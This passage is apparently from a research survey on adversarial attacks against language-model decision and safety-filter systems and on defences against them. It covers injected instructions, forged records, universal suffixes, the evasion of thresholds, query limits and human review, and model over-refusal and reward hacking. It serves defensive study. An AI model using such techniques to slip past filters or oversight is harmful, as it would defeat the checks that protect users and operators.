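Edits that might have changed the right answer were removed before the models were compared. Two other language models answered each edited question without seeing the reference answer, and an edit passed only if both still gave that answer. Of Jev's correct decisions, 69.7 per cent were changed by at least one edit, but only 36.6 per cent were changed by an edit that passed this check. For the other five models, the rates fell from 38.9–51.9 per cent to 12.5–22.5 per cent.

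The raw rates are clearly too high, but the checked rates may be too low. The check discards successful attacks that leave the right answer unchanged if they also fool one of the two checking models.

The same added instructions affected the models very differently. With the instructions in the judged text, at least one of four versions produced the attacker's chosen answer on 12.1 per cent of Liquid D1's correct decisions, 41.9 per cent of Jev's and 62.4 per cent of OpenJEV's (a different model from Open-Jev, which averages over each option). All three models return probabilities for a closed set of options, so this feature alone can't explain the fivefold difference.

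For the final comparison, Lan and colleagues selected 141 edits and 374 added instructions, favouring those that had fooled more of the first six models. The other 24 configurations played no part in the selection. Five families in the list include models of clearly different sizes. Comparing the smallest and largest in each gives these accuracies under attack:

| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | With edits | With added instructions |
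|---|---|---|---|
| OneJev | 4 and 27 | 57.4% and 62.4% | 39.3% and 8.3% |
| Imajev | 4 and 9 | 55.4% and 60.4% | 50.8% and 25.3% |
| KEV | 9 and 27 | 51.1% and 69.5% | 59.1% and 32.1% |
| StandardOne | 3 and 8 | 58.9% and 61.7% | 47.1% and 41.2% |
| Decision 2.0 | 9 and 27 | 61.7% and 70.2% | 58.6% and 40.4% |

In every model family, the larger model coped better than the smaller one with edits but worse with added instructions. The larger model was more accurate on the unattacked versions of the instruction questions. Larger models are probably better at recovering the meaning of damaged text and more likely to follow instructions, including those they should ignore.

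Models within a family differ in more than size. KEV's two models, for example, build on different generations of Qwen. OneJev's 9-billion-parameter model did slightly better with added instructions than its 4-billion-parameter one. The selection also favoured attacks that had worked on the smaller KEV model, which should have made it look worse than the larger one, but the smaller model still did better against added instructions. These results should be read with some caution because obeying an instruction inside the developer's question is less obviously a mistake than obeying one in a stranger's text.

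Rankings also depend on the attack. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 57.2 per cent accuracy with the added instructions, while Jev's accuracy fell to 8.3 per cent. In *JevBreak*, however, Luna was far easier to attack than Jev. Lan and colleagues had favoured texts that worked on Jev, which made Jev look worse. Their texts were also mostly plain commands, which affect Luna much less than false records do.

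### Encoders, decoders and new versions

The evidence on architecture is more limited. Most language models are decoders, which predict one token after another, but some decision models are encoders. GLiNER2.5, an encoder with 340 million parameters, had the lowest attack success rate of all 30 configurations on the edits, at 11.4 per cent. But it had answered only 49.6 per cent of the unedited questions correctly, so that rate is based on 70 correct decisions, of which about eight flipped.

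In Lan and colleagues' test, added instructions moved GLiNER2.5 to the attacker's chosen answer 55.3 per cent of the time, and Birur and colleagues' adaptive search almost always succeeded against it. GLiNER2.5 is far smaller than most of the decoders, so its results can't separate the effect of architecture from those of size and skill. On misleading labels, the encoders LAYA and VON failed in much the same way as the decoders Qwen and Mistral.

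The two versions of Jev have the same interface, so differences between their results should mainly reflect changes in the model, apart from the randomness of the search. Birur and colleagues' search had the same outcome on both versions for 817 of 981 targets. The newer version's additional failures were concentrated in a task that assigns companies to industries, so an update can improve average results while making a particular use less safe.

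Different kinds of models shared many weaknesses. All seven systems in *JevBreak* initially answered correctly on the same 641 targets, and the attacks succeeded against every system on 72 of them. If each system had failed independently at its overall rate, the expected number would have been about 20. Some records and wrong answers are therefore easy to attack on almost any model.

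## Studies of safety filters and applications in use

Most safety filters that use option scoring come down to one comparison. The developer asks whether a message is unsafe, the model returns P(unsafe), and the software flags the message if that probability is at least t, a threshold the developer has chosen. To get a harmful message through, an attacker has to lower its log-odds by more than

log [P(unsafe) / (1 − P(unsafe))] − log [t / (1 − t)]

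To get a message that the model rates at 0.95 past the filter, an attack must lower the log-odds of the "harmful" answer by 2.94 nats with a threshold of 0.5 and by 3.56 nats with a threshold of 0.35. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 0.62 nats to the shift needed for each harmful message, but the filter then also flags every harmless message rated between 0.35 and 0.5.

TypeSafe publishes a recipe for filtering messages with Jev, and *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its tests. Jev answers four yes-no questions about each message, covering jailbreak attempts, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and rates the severity. The software sends a message to human review if the probability of a yes to any question reaches 0.35, and blocks it at 0.70. A high severity rating turns a review into a block. An attacker therefore has to bring all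 four probabilities below 0.35 for the message to pass, because lowering the severity rating alone can only turn a block into a review. But the recipe is public, so an attacker doesn't have to guess the questions.

### Why accuracy hides the direction of errors

Failing open and failing closed each have their own rate:

fail-open rate = harmful messages allowed / all harmful messages

fail-closed rate = harmless messages blocked / all harmless messages

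Accuracy mixes the two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and three filters each judge 900 messages correctly:

| Filter | Harmful allowed | Harmless blocked | Accuracy | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 5.6% |
| C | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0% | 11.1% |

Filter A allows every message, so an attack would have no blocked harmful messages to get through. Filter C blocks every harmful message, but an attack that got all of them past it would still leave it with 80 per cent accuracy.

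Jev's results without an attack show the same problem. Li and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items and counted review as flagging. In a phishing task, Jev judged 81 per cent of emails correctly, allowing 38 per cent of the phishing emails and flagging none of the legitimate ones. In a moderation task, it judged 76 per cent of requests correctly, allowing 21 per cent of the harmful requests and flagging 27 per cent of the harmless ones. That last figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark that makes them resemble harmful ones.

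A model's scores can separate two classes well and still lead to many errors if the threshold is badly placed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, used Jev to detect AI-generated text in two benchmarks. On one of them, Jev ranked AI-written texts above human ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), but a threshold of 0.5 still misclassified many texts. Choosing the threshold on separate labelled examples raised average accuracy across the two benchmarks from 78 to 89 per cent. With thresholds chosen the same way, Jev was 87 to 99 per cent accurate on six benchmarks of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful content.

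The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on balanced examples. This assumes that blocking a harmless message is as bad as missing a harmful one, and that half of all messages are harmful. Neither assumption is likely to be true of a working filter. The examples also contained no text optimised against Jev, so thresholds that suit them may leave too little margin against text that is.

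### Questions that a decision model can't refuse

Someone can misuse a decision model by asking it for a harmful judgement, such as whether a dangerous plan would work, without trying to mislead it. Two common protections in chat models are refusal and a separate filter that can block the reply. A decision model has to return one of the caller's options, so it can't refuse unless the caller includes refusal as an option. An output filter that looks for dangerous text has only a label and a number to check.

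Wang and colleagues obtained ten statistics from Jev that GPT-6 had declined to give, such as regional income levels and disease counts. All ten came from public sources, so this example could do little harm. The researchers also report, however, that Jev's judgements helped make harmful plans more practical.

This weakness comes from the interface, since a chat model could refuse the same question. It differs from a flipped filter verdict because Jev's answers may be entirely correct. Protection has to act on the request, for example by screening questions before they reach the model or watching for suspicious series of questions.

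### The same attacks on different kinds of filter

Li and colleagues tested Jev alongside five general language models acting as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models. They also tested two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, on the tasks that needed only one yes-no decision. Every system received the same attack content, in 50 variants. The five judges wrote their probabilities as text, so the comparison helps show whether option scoring is at fault.

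In the moderation task, eight kinds of false record, including forged approvals and forged results of earlier checks, didn't get any flagged requests past Jev. They got at most 9 per cent of flagged requests past any of the five judges, and much of that could be noise. GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5 per cent of its moderation decisions when it received the same request again, compared with 1.0 per cent for Jev.

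Adding one sentence that made the message ask for something milder had a much larger effect. It got 54 and 56 per cent of flagged requests past the two GPT judges, 15 to 28 per cent past the GLM judges and 9 per cent past Jev. It is debatable whether these are mistakes. The GPT judges may have been right that answering the milder request would do little harm, while Jev reacted to the harmful request that was still in the message. Li and colleagues didn't record what a chatbot would have replied, so the result shows that Jev is stricter but doesn't show that it is right more often. This strictness may also explain why Jev flagged 27 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the other judges.

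The attacks ranked differently in phishing detection. False records that had failed in the moderation task got 19 to 29 per cent of flagged emails past Jev. Records that stated a verdict on the email worked better than those that only claimed authority, which fits Birur and colleagues' findings on false claims of an earlier decision. The strongest combination succeeded 29 per cent of the time on Jev, 28 and 33 per cent on the GPT judges, and 8 to 11 per cent on the GLM judges.

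These rates exclude the emails that each system missed without an attack. Of 100 phishing emails, Jev missed 38 without an attack, and the strongest combination got another 18 through, so Jev caught only 44. The GLM judges would still have caught roughly 68 to 75. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does better when a decision depends on one clear cue than when it requires weighing a whole message. This is plausible but rests on a single set of emails. The GPT judges don't use option scoring and were about as vulnerable as Jev, so the scoring method alone can't explain the results.

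The purpose-built classifiers were not reliably safer. A sentence claiming that the email had a harmless purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62 per cent of the phishing emails it had previously caught, the highest rate in the study, but had no effect on Jev. The same sentence raised the share of injected instructions that Prompt Guard 2 detected from 66 to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues think that a model trained to find injections treats a statement about its input as a sign of an injection.

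An adaptive search limited to eight queries per request got 5 of 50 blocked requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. These results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The search chose from only nine phrases, most of them already known to work on language-model judges, which favours Jev. Other attacks on Jev have used dozens or thousands of queries.

The researchers also tried to make the filters flag more harmless requests. Adding a sentence to these requests raised the share that the GLM judges flagged from 9–12 per cent to 19–31 per cent, but had no clear effect on Jev or the GPT judges.

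Safety filters can distort the experiments that test them. When Li and colleagues first had the requests translated into Chinese, the translating model silently refused 43 per cent of them. Jev then looked much more robust than the other judges, with an attack success rate of 8 per cent, compared with 23 to 38 per cent for the others. Once the researchers had proper translations of every request, all six judges had rates between 8 and 14 per cent.

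### Verdicts on agents' actions and on comments

Filters also read logs of what an AI agent has done and decide whether its actions were safe. *FlipJev* used its black-box search to find one universal suffix for each of two benchmarks of such logs. On ATBench, the suffix changed Jev's verdict from unsafe to safe on 9 of 30 held-out unsafe logs. With so few logs, the true rate could be from 15 to 49 per cent. On R-Judge, the other suffix flipped only 1 of 30.

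The suffixes shifted scores far more consistently than they changed verdicts. Both suffixes lowered the score of every held-out log by more than 0.05, while neutral filler of the same length did so for at most two logs per benchmark. On average, the ATBench suffix moved the score two thirds of the way to the threshold for a safe verdict. An operator who reads the logs with the worst scores first would therefore reach the attacked logs later, even if Jev still called them unsafe.

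Birur and colleagues included two trust-and-safety tasks in their attacks on seven decision models. In one, the model decides whether a message is an attack, and in the other, whether a comment is toxic. These tasks account for only 45 of the study's 990 targets, and success rates varied greatly between tasks, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how a toxicity filter would perform under attack.

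Counting all successes together also mixes two kinds of error. A successful attack on the toxicity task may mean that the filter allows a toxic comment or suppresses a harmless one. Anyone choosing a filter would need a separate rate for each error.

### Sending uncertain cases to review

The usual safeguard is to act only on confident decisions and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. This works well when there is no attacker. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev decide which of two answers was better and sent its less confident decisions to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31 per cent of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the cost. On two new sets of questions that were harder for Jev, the system sent 74 per cent of pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy.

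Jev's confidence was less useful for spotting errors when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. In those cases, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct decision 76 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the styles matched. No search program had optimised these answers, so a deliberate attack might make confidence even less useful.

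Tang and Zheng found that most early studies in which a decision model replaced one step of a fixed process didn't report where low-confidence cases went. They also cite evidence that a second model may repeat the first one's confident errors, in which case passing it the decision achieves little.

The threshold itself needs care. Jev's multiple-choice answers come with a separate confidence figure, which Li and colleagues give as

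confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and p the highest probability. A confidence of 0.7 requires a probability of 0.85 with two options but only 0.73 with ten. A developer who adds options and keeps the old threshold will therefore accept less probable answers.

An attack that produces a confident wrong answer avoids review altogether. To measure this risk, Birur and colleagues define threshold exposure:

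threshold exposure = attacks that produce a confident wrong answer / all attacks on confident correct decisions

An answer counts as confident if its probability is at least the review threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, exposure was between 0.3 and 4.9 per cent for both versions of Jev, Clef and strands-2B. It was about 20 per cent for decider-4b and GPT-6 Luna, and nearly 90 per cent for GLiNER2.5, which typically gave the attacker's answer a probability of 0.99.

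Review would thus have caught most of the successful attacks on Jev, but the test probably makes it look more effective than it is. The search stopped once the wrong answer was about 1.2 times as probable as its strongest rival and a repeat query confirmed it. An attacker who knew about the 0.85 threshold would try to push the probability that high. Xu and colleagues' attack often raised a wrong option's probability to 0.7 or more, so a threshold of 0.7 would offer much less protection.

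Attacks that fail to change the answer can still overload human reviewers. Depending on the model, 66 to 91 per cent of these failed attacks pushed the right answer's score below 0.85, which would have sent the case to review. If reviewers can read 200 messages a day and an attacker sends 1,000, the operator has to leave messages waiting or let some through unread. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but makes it easier for an attacker to flood the review queue.

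Li and colleagues found no confident wrong passes in the moderation task. The sentence that asked for something milder got seven flagged requests past Jev, but Jev's confidence in its severity rating was below 0.7 each time, so a check on that confidence would have sent all seven to a reviewer. With only seven cases, though, the true share of wrong passes that are confident could be as high as 35 per cent. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested seven small open models as guardrails for AI agents and found that when an attack reversed a decision, the new decision was no less confident than the original.

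### Decision models in public software

Ling, Xue and Ye (2026), in *Jev in the Wild*, found 2,170 public GitHub projects that used Jev by 22 September 2026, a week after Jev's release. They classed 175 (8 per cent) as safety and governance, of which 82 were for review and approval and 93 for security and compliance. Projects outside that category also used Jev for screening. Jev judged some attribute of its input in 77 per cent of all projects and selected an action in 31 per cent. Content filtering was also common in search and memory projects, though there it probably often means discarding irrelevant material.

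An AI agent classified the projects, and a second agent checked the main labels. The count excludes private and commercial software, which probably contains many of the filters in use, and a public project may have no users. The 8 per cent therefore mostly reflects early experiments rather than decisions that affect people.

In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied what a manipulated answer does inside a program. They inspected the 356 most popular of 1,711 public Jev projects and found that text from outside could reach one of Jev's decisions in 228 of them. They ran these applications with ordinary and manipulated text and compared what the programs did. The manipulated text changed the program's decision in 1,853 of 2,273 tests, or 81.5 per cent.

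This figure isn't comparable with the attack success rates in other studies, because it counts any changed decision, whether or not the original was correct. Each program also applies its own rule to Jev's answer, so a small change in the answer can change the decision. LiteLLM, for example, discards text whose relevance Jev rates below 0.2. In one test, the rating rose from 0.19 to 0.21, a shift of about an eighth of a nat, which could be random variation. Random variation can't explain most of the results, though, because in a smaller test on ten of the applications, asking Jev three times and taking the majority answer lowered the rate only from 78.7 to 77.6 per cent.

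An attack can also succeed without changing the option Jev chooses. One trading program ignores market news if Jev's confidence in its classification is below 0.5. Manipulated text left the classification negative but lowered the confidence from 0.70 to 0.16, so the program discarded a valid warning. A test that checked only Jev's chosen option would have recorded no effect.

With help from a language model, Luo and colleagues class 98.6 per cent of the changed decisions as potentially unsafe, a broad label. More than nine in ten of these cases fall under "information contamination", which includes suppressing a warning and letting untrusted text into a later step. Only 58 cases, in ten applications, changed the outcome of a validation or security check, the category closest to a safety filter. Another five, all in one application, affected access rights.

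The researchers replaced Jev in the same ten applications with nine general language models that wrote their answers instead of scoring options, and replayed the same texts. Averaged across the applications, decisions changed in 79.8 per cent of tests with Jev and in 50.7 to 66.8 per cent with the other models. The researchers had developed the texts against Jev, which put it at a disadvantage.

Neither Ling and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues document a real attack on a working filter. Luo and colleagues ran the applications in isolated test environments, without live systems, real user data or real trades, and describe the consequences as potential. They reported their findings to the applications' maintainers, and the *FlipJev* researchers sent their suffixes to TypeSafe before publication. A real attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because the program's records would contain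 a permitted answer with an ordinary-looking probability.

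## Tests of defences

A defence can block nearly every attack in a test and still offer little protection. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of the attack texts that someone might write. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with 64 of them gets at least one through with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

An attacker who learns from each failed attempt should need fewer attempts, so testing a defence only against a fixed list of texts does not show whether it works against attackers who adapt. For example, texts that worked on GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API mostly failed in chat, but a new search in chat succeeded far more often. To test a defence properly, researchers have to search for new attacks while it is in place.

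Few defences of option scoring have been tested by searching for attacks against them. Azizi and colleagues ran such a search against three defences in *One Word Opens the Gate*, and Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) ran one against six in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) searched for attacks on models they had trained to resist them. The results below for contextual calibration and preference training don't come from such a search.

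### Correcting the scores

Contextual calibration removes a model's existing preference for certain options. The software sends the question once with an empty text, then divides every later answer by the result:

corrected P(option | text) ∝ P(option | text) / P(option | empty text)

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a filter gives "allow" a probability of 0.70 for an empty message and 0.60 for a real one. Dividing each option's probability for the real message by its probability for the empty one gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "allow" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "block". These rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the filter now blocks the message. In nats, the correction subtracts the empty message's margin of 0.85 from the real message's margin of 0.41, leaving −0.44.

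The extra request adds almost no overhead because the software can store the answer. But the correction doesn't cancel an attack. A suffix that moves the margin by 2 nats also moves the corrected margin by 2 nats, since the empty text doesn't contain the suffix. Calibration only changes how much the attacker has to move the margin to flip the decision, and it reduces that amount for a filter that leans towards "block".

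Calibration can also do harm without any attacker. In *Labels Override Definitions*, Azizi and colleagues applied it to PolicyBench, their synthetic support tickets. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction:

| Model | Meaningful labels | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA, typed-decisions version | 74.2% → 78.1% | 89.3% → 85.1% |
| LAYA, general version | 79.1% → 71.6% | 86.9% → 82.9% |
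| VON | 85.2% → 50.0% | 85.2% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% → 86.3% | 90.9% → 91.7% |

Calibration with an empty request reduced VON to exactly the level of guessing. The empty request still contains the option definitions, which VON relies on entirely, so calibration divided out information that VON needed. Azizi and colleagues recommend calibration only for models whose answers depend on the labels, but the general version of LAYA is such a model and still lost 7.5 points when the labels were meaningful. Developers should test calibration on examples with known answers before using it.

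The same paper tests three other mitigations for misleading labels. A developer can check whether a model needs them by asking the same question twice, changing the labels but not the definitions, and seeing whether the probabilities differ.

Renaming the options A and B improved the typed-decisions version of LAYA by 15.1 points on PolicyBench but worsened it by 5.2 points on ordinary classification tasks, where the class names are useful. Telling the model to ignore the labels gained only 1.4 points on PolicyBench. The last mitigation sends each ticket with both sets of labels and flags it if the two answers differ. It flagged 19 per cent of tickets, about nine in ten of which were errors, but missed a third of all errors. Accuracy on the unflagged tickets was 89.2 per cent, almost the same as with neutral labels on all the tickets, so the check is mainly useful where the labels have to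 keep their meaning. None of these tests involved an attacker who writes the judged text.

Averaging over option orders counters a model's preference for certain positions. The software sends the question with the options in several orders and averages each option's probability. Suppose the evidence favours X over Y by 0.5 nats, but the model adds 1 nat to whichever option comes first. X then gets a probability of 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so X correctly wins. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations put each option in every position once, which takes four requests instead of one.

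Averaging over option orders does little to reduce the bias that an attacker's sentence creates towards one answer, because the sentence appears in the judged text whatever the order. Averaging also explains little of the resistance to attack in Raina and colleagues' summary comparisons, which were almost as resistant with a fixed order.

Azizi and colleagues tested a related defence, which averages over three sets of neutral labels, against an attacker who writes part of a tool's output. They used GuardBench, a set of synthetic actions by AI agents that a model must allow or block under one of six written policies. Any filter that blocks more actions is harder to trick into allowing one, so they compared each defended model with an undefended one whose threshold they had shifted until it blocked the same number of actions that the policies permit.

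In this comparison, averaging lowered the fail-open rate in 10 of 18 combinations of model and policy, made no difference in 6 and raised it in 2. The 6 ties all came from VON, which does not receive the labels. Renaming the options to A and B alone did nearly as well, lowering the rate in 9 combinations and raising it in 2, so most of the benefit seems to come from neutral labels rather than averaging.

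The benefit of neutral labels also depends on the task. When LAYA screened real messages for jailbreaks, neutral labels cut its fail-open rate under attack from 63.2 to 3.5 per cent. With these labels, it still allowed 68.0 per cent of the attacked messages that it should have blocked when screening for prompt injections, and 84.6 per cent when screening for toxic content.

### Warnings in the prompt

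A developer can tell the model to distrust the judged text. This adds only a few tokens to the prompt and needs no access to the weights, but the model has to identify which words the warning applies to, and the attacker writes some of those words.

Liou and colleagues wrote five warnings telling Qwen3-8B to focus on the question and ignore outside directives. They chose the one that worked best against the most damaging kind of directive in their benchmark. Across all the directives, however, this warning raised the attack success rate from 18.3 to 31.3 per cent. The rate also rose from 13.0 to 25.8 per cent when the model chose a tool, and from 17.8 to 18.8 per cent when it judged responses. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, so the warning hadn't just made the model worse at the questions. The researchers also found that a directive could disturb the model's reasoning even when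 the model didn't choose the option containing it.

In *FlipJev*, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted did not weaken five of the nine universal suffixes. The search program used Jev's answers with the warning in place only to break ties between suffixes, so the suffixes were barely optimised to defeat it. This makes the warning's failure more telling, since even a defence that withstands a fixed attack may fail against a better one.

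*One Word Opens the Gate* tests a warning against an attacker who can change an option label. An attacker might be able to do this because some software reads its labels from a configuration file or an outside tool's description. With ordinary labels, Qwen2.5-7B allowed about 5 per cent of the prohibited actions in GuardBench. Azizi and colleagues tried 198 names for the "allow" option, and the most damaging one raised that share to 100 per cent.

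They then told the model to judge only by the definitions. This cut the fail-open rate for the name that had worked best to 4 per cent, but a new search through the same 198 names brought the rate back to 100 per cent on all six policies. Retesting only the original name would therefore have made the defence look successful. The instruction did slow the attacker, since ten randomly chosen names now achieved 41 per cent instead of 88, but it made almost no difference on LAYA. Developers can block this route of attack completely by having their own software set the labels.

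Wang and colleagues ran the broadest adaptive comparison, using an attack that adds outside comments to a record. The comments may reinterpret the facts or the question but may not add facts, so they shouldn't change the right answer. One language model writes the comments, another rejects any that break these rules, and Jev's probabilities guide the search. The attack flipped 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7 per cent). A separate model later confirmed that the comments followed the rules in 65 of these cases.

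The researchers first replayed the 75 successful attacks against each defence, then ran a new search with the defence in place:

| Defence | Known attacks blocked | Fall in attack success after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to distrust the comments | 55% | 30% |
| Markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| Markers in place of the spaces in the comments | 49% | 24% |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
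| Sending uncertain answers to review | 64% | 38% |
| Discarding comments that reinterpret the question | 65% | 62% |

The replay made the first three defences look about twice as effective as they were. But each new search covered only about 60 decisions, so the differences between defences are uncertain. The instruction, for example, reduced successful attacks from 20 to 14.

The last defence in the table has Jev check whether any comment changes or reinterprets the question, and discards the comments if one does. It worked best, but eight decisions still flipped, six of them through other kinds of argument. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments it would discard. The four prompt changes barely reduced accuracy, losing at most five correct answers out of 300.

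The defences also worked less well on other models. On strands, a small open decision model, the instruction blocked only 2 of 57 known attacks. Replacing spaces with markers was the best of the four prompt changes on three models and the worst on another, so a developer can't rely on results from a different model to choose one.

### Training models to resist attacks

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked texts so that it responds to them correctly. Tamber and colleagues applied it to three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers and rerankers, which find and order passages for search systems, and reward models, which rate answers during the training of other language models. Attacks on these models have clear criteria for success, such as an irrelevant passage outranking a relevant one.

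One of their methods alters a text and penalises the model if the alteration raises its score:

penalty = w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original text)²

The constant w sets the strength of the training. With w = 1, a passage that rises from 2.0 to 2.5 gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that falls to 1.8 gets none. The researchers altered the texts by making simple spelling and word changes, by swapping tokens, using gradients to choose the swaps, or by inserting unrelated sentences. Another method shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

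Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often protected poorly against others. Combining several methods worked better. The combination could protect a model against a particular attack better than training on that attack alone, and could also improve the model's performance on its ordinary task. Training models to give paraphrases similar scores added little protection, so the researchers left it out of the combination.

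The tests included new searches against the trained models. For attacks that edit words or tokens, the search kept the 16 best versions of a text and tried 256 changes at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates per text. Smaller search budgets made the models look more robust than they were. One attack, which was not used in training, swapped in words suggested by a language model.

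The researchers also used their reward models to train other language models. This is a more demanding test than a fixed list of edits, because a model in training learns to write whatever earns a high score and so acts as an adaptive attacker. The combined method reduced reward hacking, in which answers earn high scores without being good. But none of the attacks in the study used false records or flawed arguments, which were among the most effective against decision models, so it is unclear how well the method would protect against those attacks.

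Liou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its reactions to directives. Other language models sorted its responses by whether they followed, were swayed by, ignored or openly rejected the directive. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones. The other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), lets the model write new responses and rewards it with 0 to 3 points, with 3 for openly rejecting the directive. These are the attack success rates:

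| Training | Multiple-choice questions | Judging responses | Choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| DPO | 15.4% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| PPO | 14.3% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The training data didn't include the test's multiple-choice questions or its other two tasks, so the benefit carried over to new material. It may not carry over to new attacks, because the training and test used the same 16 kinds of directive and nobody searched for directives that would defeat the trained models. The models answered by writing text, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would affect option scores.

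General safety training was not an adequate defence. Qwen3Guard, a version of Qwen3 trained to detect harmful content, had an attack success rate of 34.1 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Even without an attack, it was less accurate than the ordinary version, at 63.2 per cent compared with 73.3 per cent.

### Limiting what an attacker learns

A provider can make attacks harder to find without changing the model's decisions. One way is to round the probabilities more coarsely. If the provider rounds to steps of size d, the smallest change in log-odds that an attacker can reliably see is about

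d / [p × (1 − p)]

where p is the target's probability in a choice between two options. With two decimal places, this is 0.04 nats at p = 0.50 and 0.5 nats at p = 0.02. With one decimal place, it is 0.4 nats even at p = 0.50. A search that builds on many small improvements can then no longer see most of them, and has to try larger changes with less guidance.

Rounding to two decimal places is not enough to stop an attack; attacks on Jev and GPT-6 Luna succeeded despite it. On attacked emails, Jev's answers to identical requests vary by more than the rounding step, so an attacker can recover some of the lost detail by repeating a request and averaging the answers.

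A provider could also withhold the probabilities. When Birur and colleagues attacked Luna through its chat interface, they estimated the probabilities by sampling nine answers per attempt. If the target has a probability of 5 per cent, all nine samples will miss it 63 per cent of the time. The cost of a successful attack rose from 0.7 to 4.8 US cents, still very little. The success rate fell, but the two interfaces differed in other ways that may explain part of the fall. They didn't run their search with only the chosen option visible. In the small *JevOut* comparison, attacking without the probabilities lowered the success rate by 7.1 percentage points.

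If a provider withholds probabilities, its customers can't use them to set thresholds and send uncertain cases to a person. An operator can easily hide the probabilities from someone who files a complaint, but that person can still see them by testing the complaint on the same hosted model, unless the provider withholds them from everyone.

Query limits have a similar problem. Successful attacks in *JevBreak* took a median of 17 to 72 queries depending on the model, and Birur and colleagues point out that 60 queries spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic. A limit would do more against the *FlipJev* search, which can use 2,000 queries on a single document in about two minutes. With a limit of 100 queries a day, that search would take 20 days.

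Universal suffixes undermine even a strict query limit. An attacker can spread the roughly 50,000 queries of a *FlipJev* search over time or over several accounts. These queries would cost about $2.50 at the same price per query as the single-email searches. Using the suffix on a new document then takes no trial queries, so a query limit on the target application doesn't stop the attack. Because some suffixes transfer between questions, the attacker doesn't always need to know the operator's question.

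### Fixed rules, trusted sources and human review

In GuardBench, Azizi and colleagues tested another defence, which passes the model only the fields that a policy mentions, such as a file's destination, and leaves out the tool output that the attacker wrote. It had the best record in their equal-cost comparison, with 16 wins, two ties and no losses. But on one policy, it made LAYA block 68.7 per cent of permitted actions.

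The defence also failed against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker added false remarks to the fields that the model still read, without changing the facts. The fail-open rate rose from zero in the first test to 100 per cent on at least one policy for four of five models.

Software can remove such remarks by extracting the exact value from each field, which reduced the success of that attack to zero. Misleading values, such as an outside address containing the company's own domain name, still caused the models to err in 20 to 50 per cent of cases on average. A fixed rule that checked the same values made no errors on any of the six policies, with or without these attacks, so the model may be unnecessary where software can extract the facts reliably enough to protect it.

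GuardBench makes rule-based checks look easier than they often are, because it puts every relevant fact in a separate field. No comparable rule can decide whether a message is toxic. An application can still use code to check addresses, permissions and amounts, and leave the model only the questions that need judgement.

Another approach depends on who wrote the text rather than on its content. Wang and colleagues propose the Provenance Gate for records that contain both trusted entries and comments from outsiders. The software has the model decide a second time without the outside comments, and acts on that second decision. If the two decisions differ, it reports an attempted attack.

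The guarantee holds because the final decision depends only on the question, the original record and the trusted entries, so outside comments cannot affect it. The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input, which Jev does only approximately, and that the software labels every author correctly. The gate stopped all 75 known attacks on Jev, and searching for new ones would be pointless as long as both assumptions hold. The gate needs at most one extra request, and none if the record contains no new trusted entries.

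The gate protects by ignoring outsiders, so it cannot work in a message filter, where the outsider's message is the record being judged. It also ignores an outsider's comment that points out a real mistake unless a trusted reviewer adopts it. Before accepting a change based on trusted entries, the gate prompts the model to check whether those entries change the facts or the rule for deciding. This check held back 45.5 per cent of legitimate changes on the smallest of six models, but none on Jev.

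Human review can catch errors that rules can't, if the right cases reach the reviewer. Low confidence is a poor way to select them. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, sending nearly half of attacked traffic to review still left a fail-open rate of 25 per cent, even assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. Azizi and colleagues also tried selecting cases in which two sets of labels led to different decisions, and blocking them until they were reviewed. When the attacker searched for text that made both versions answer "allow", LAYA's fail-open rate rose from 52.5 to 71.6 per cent.
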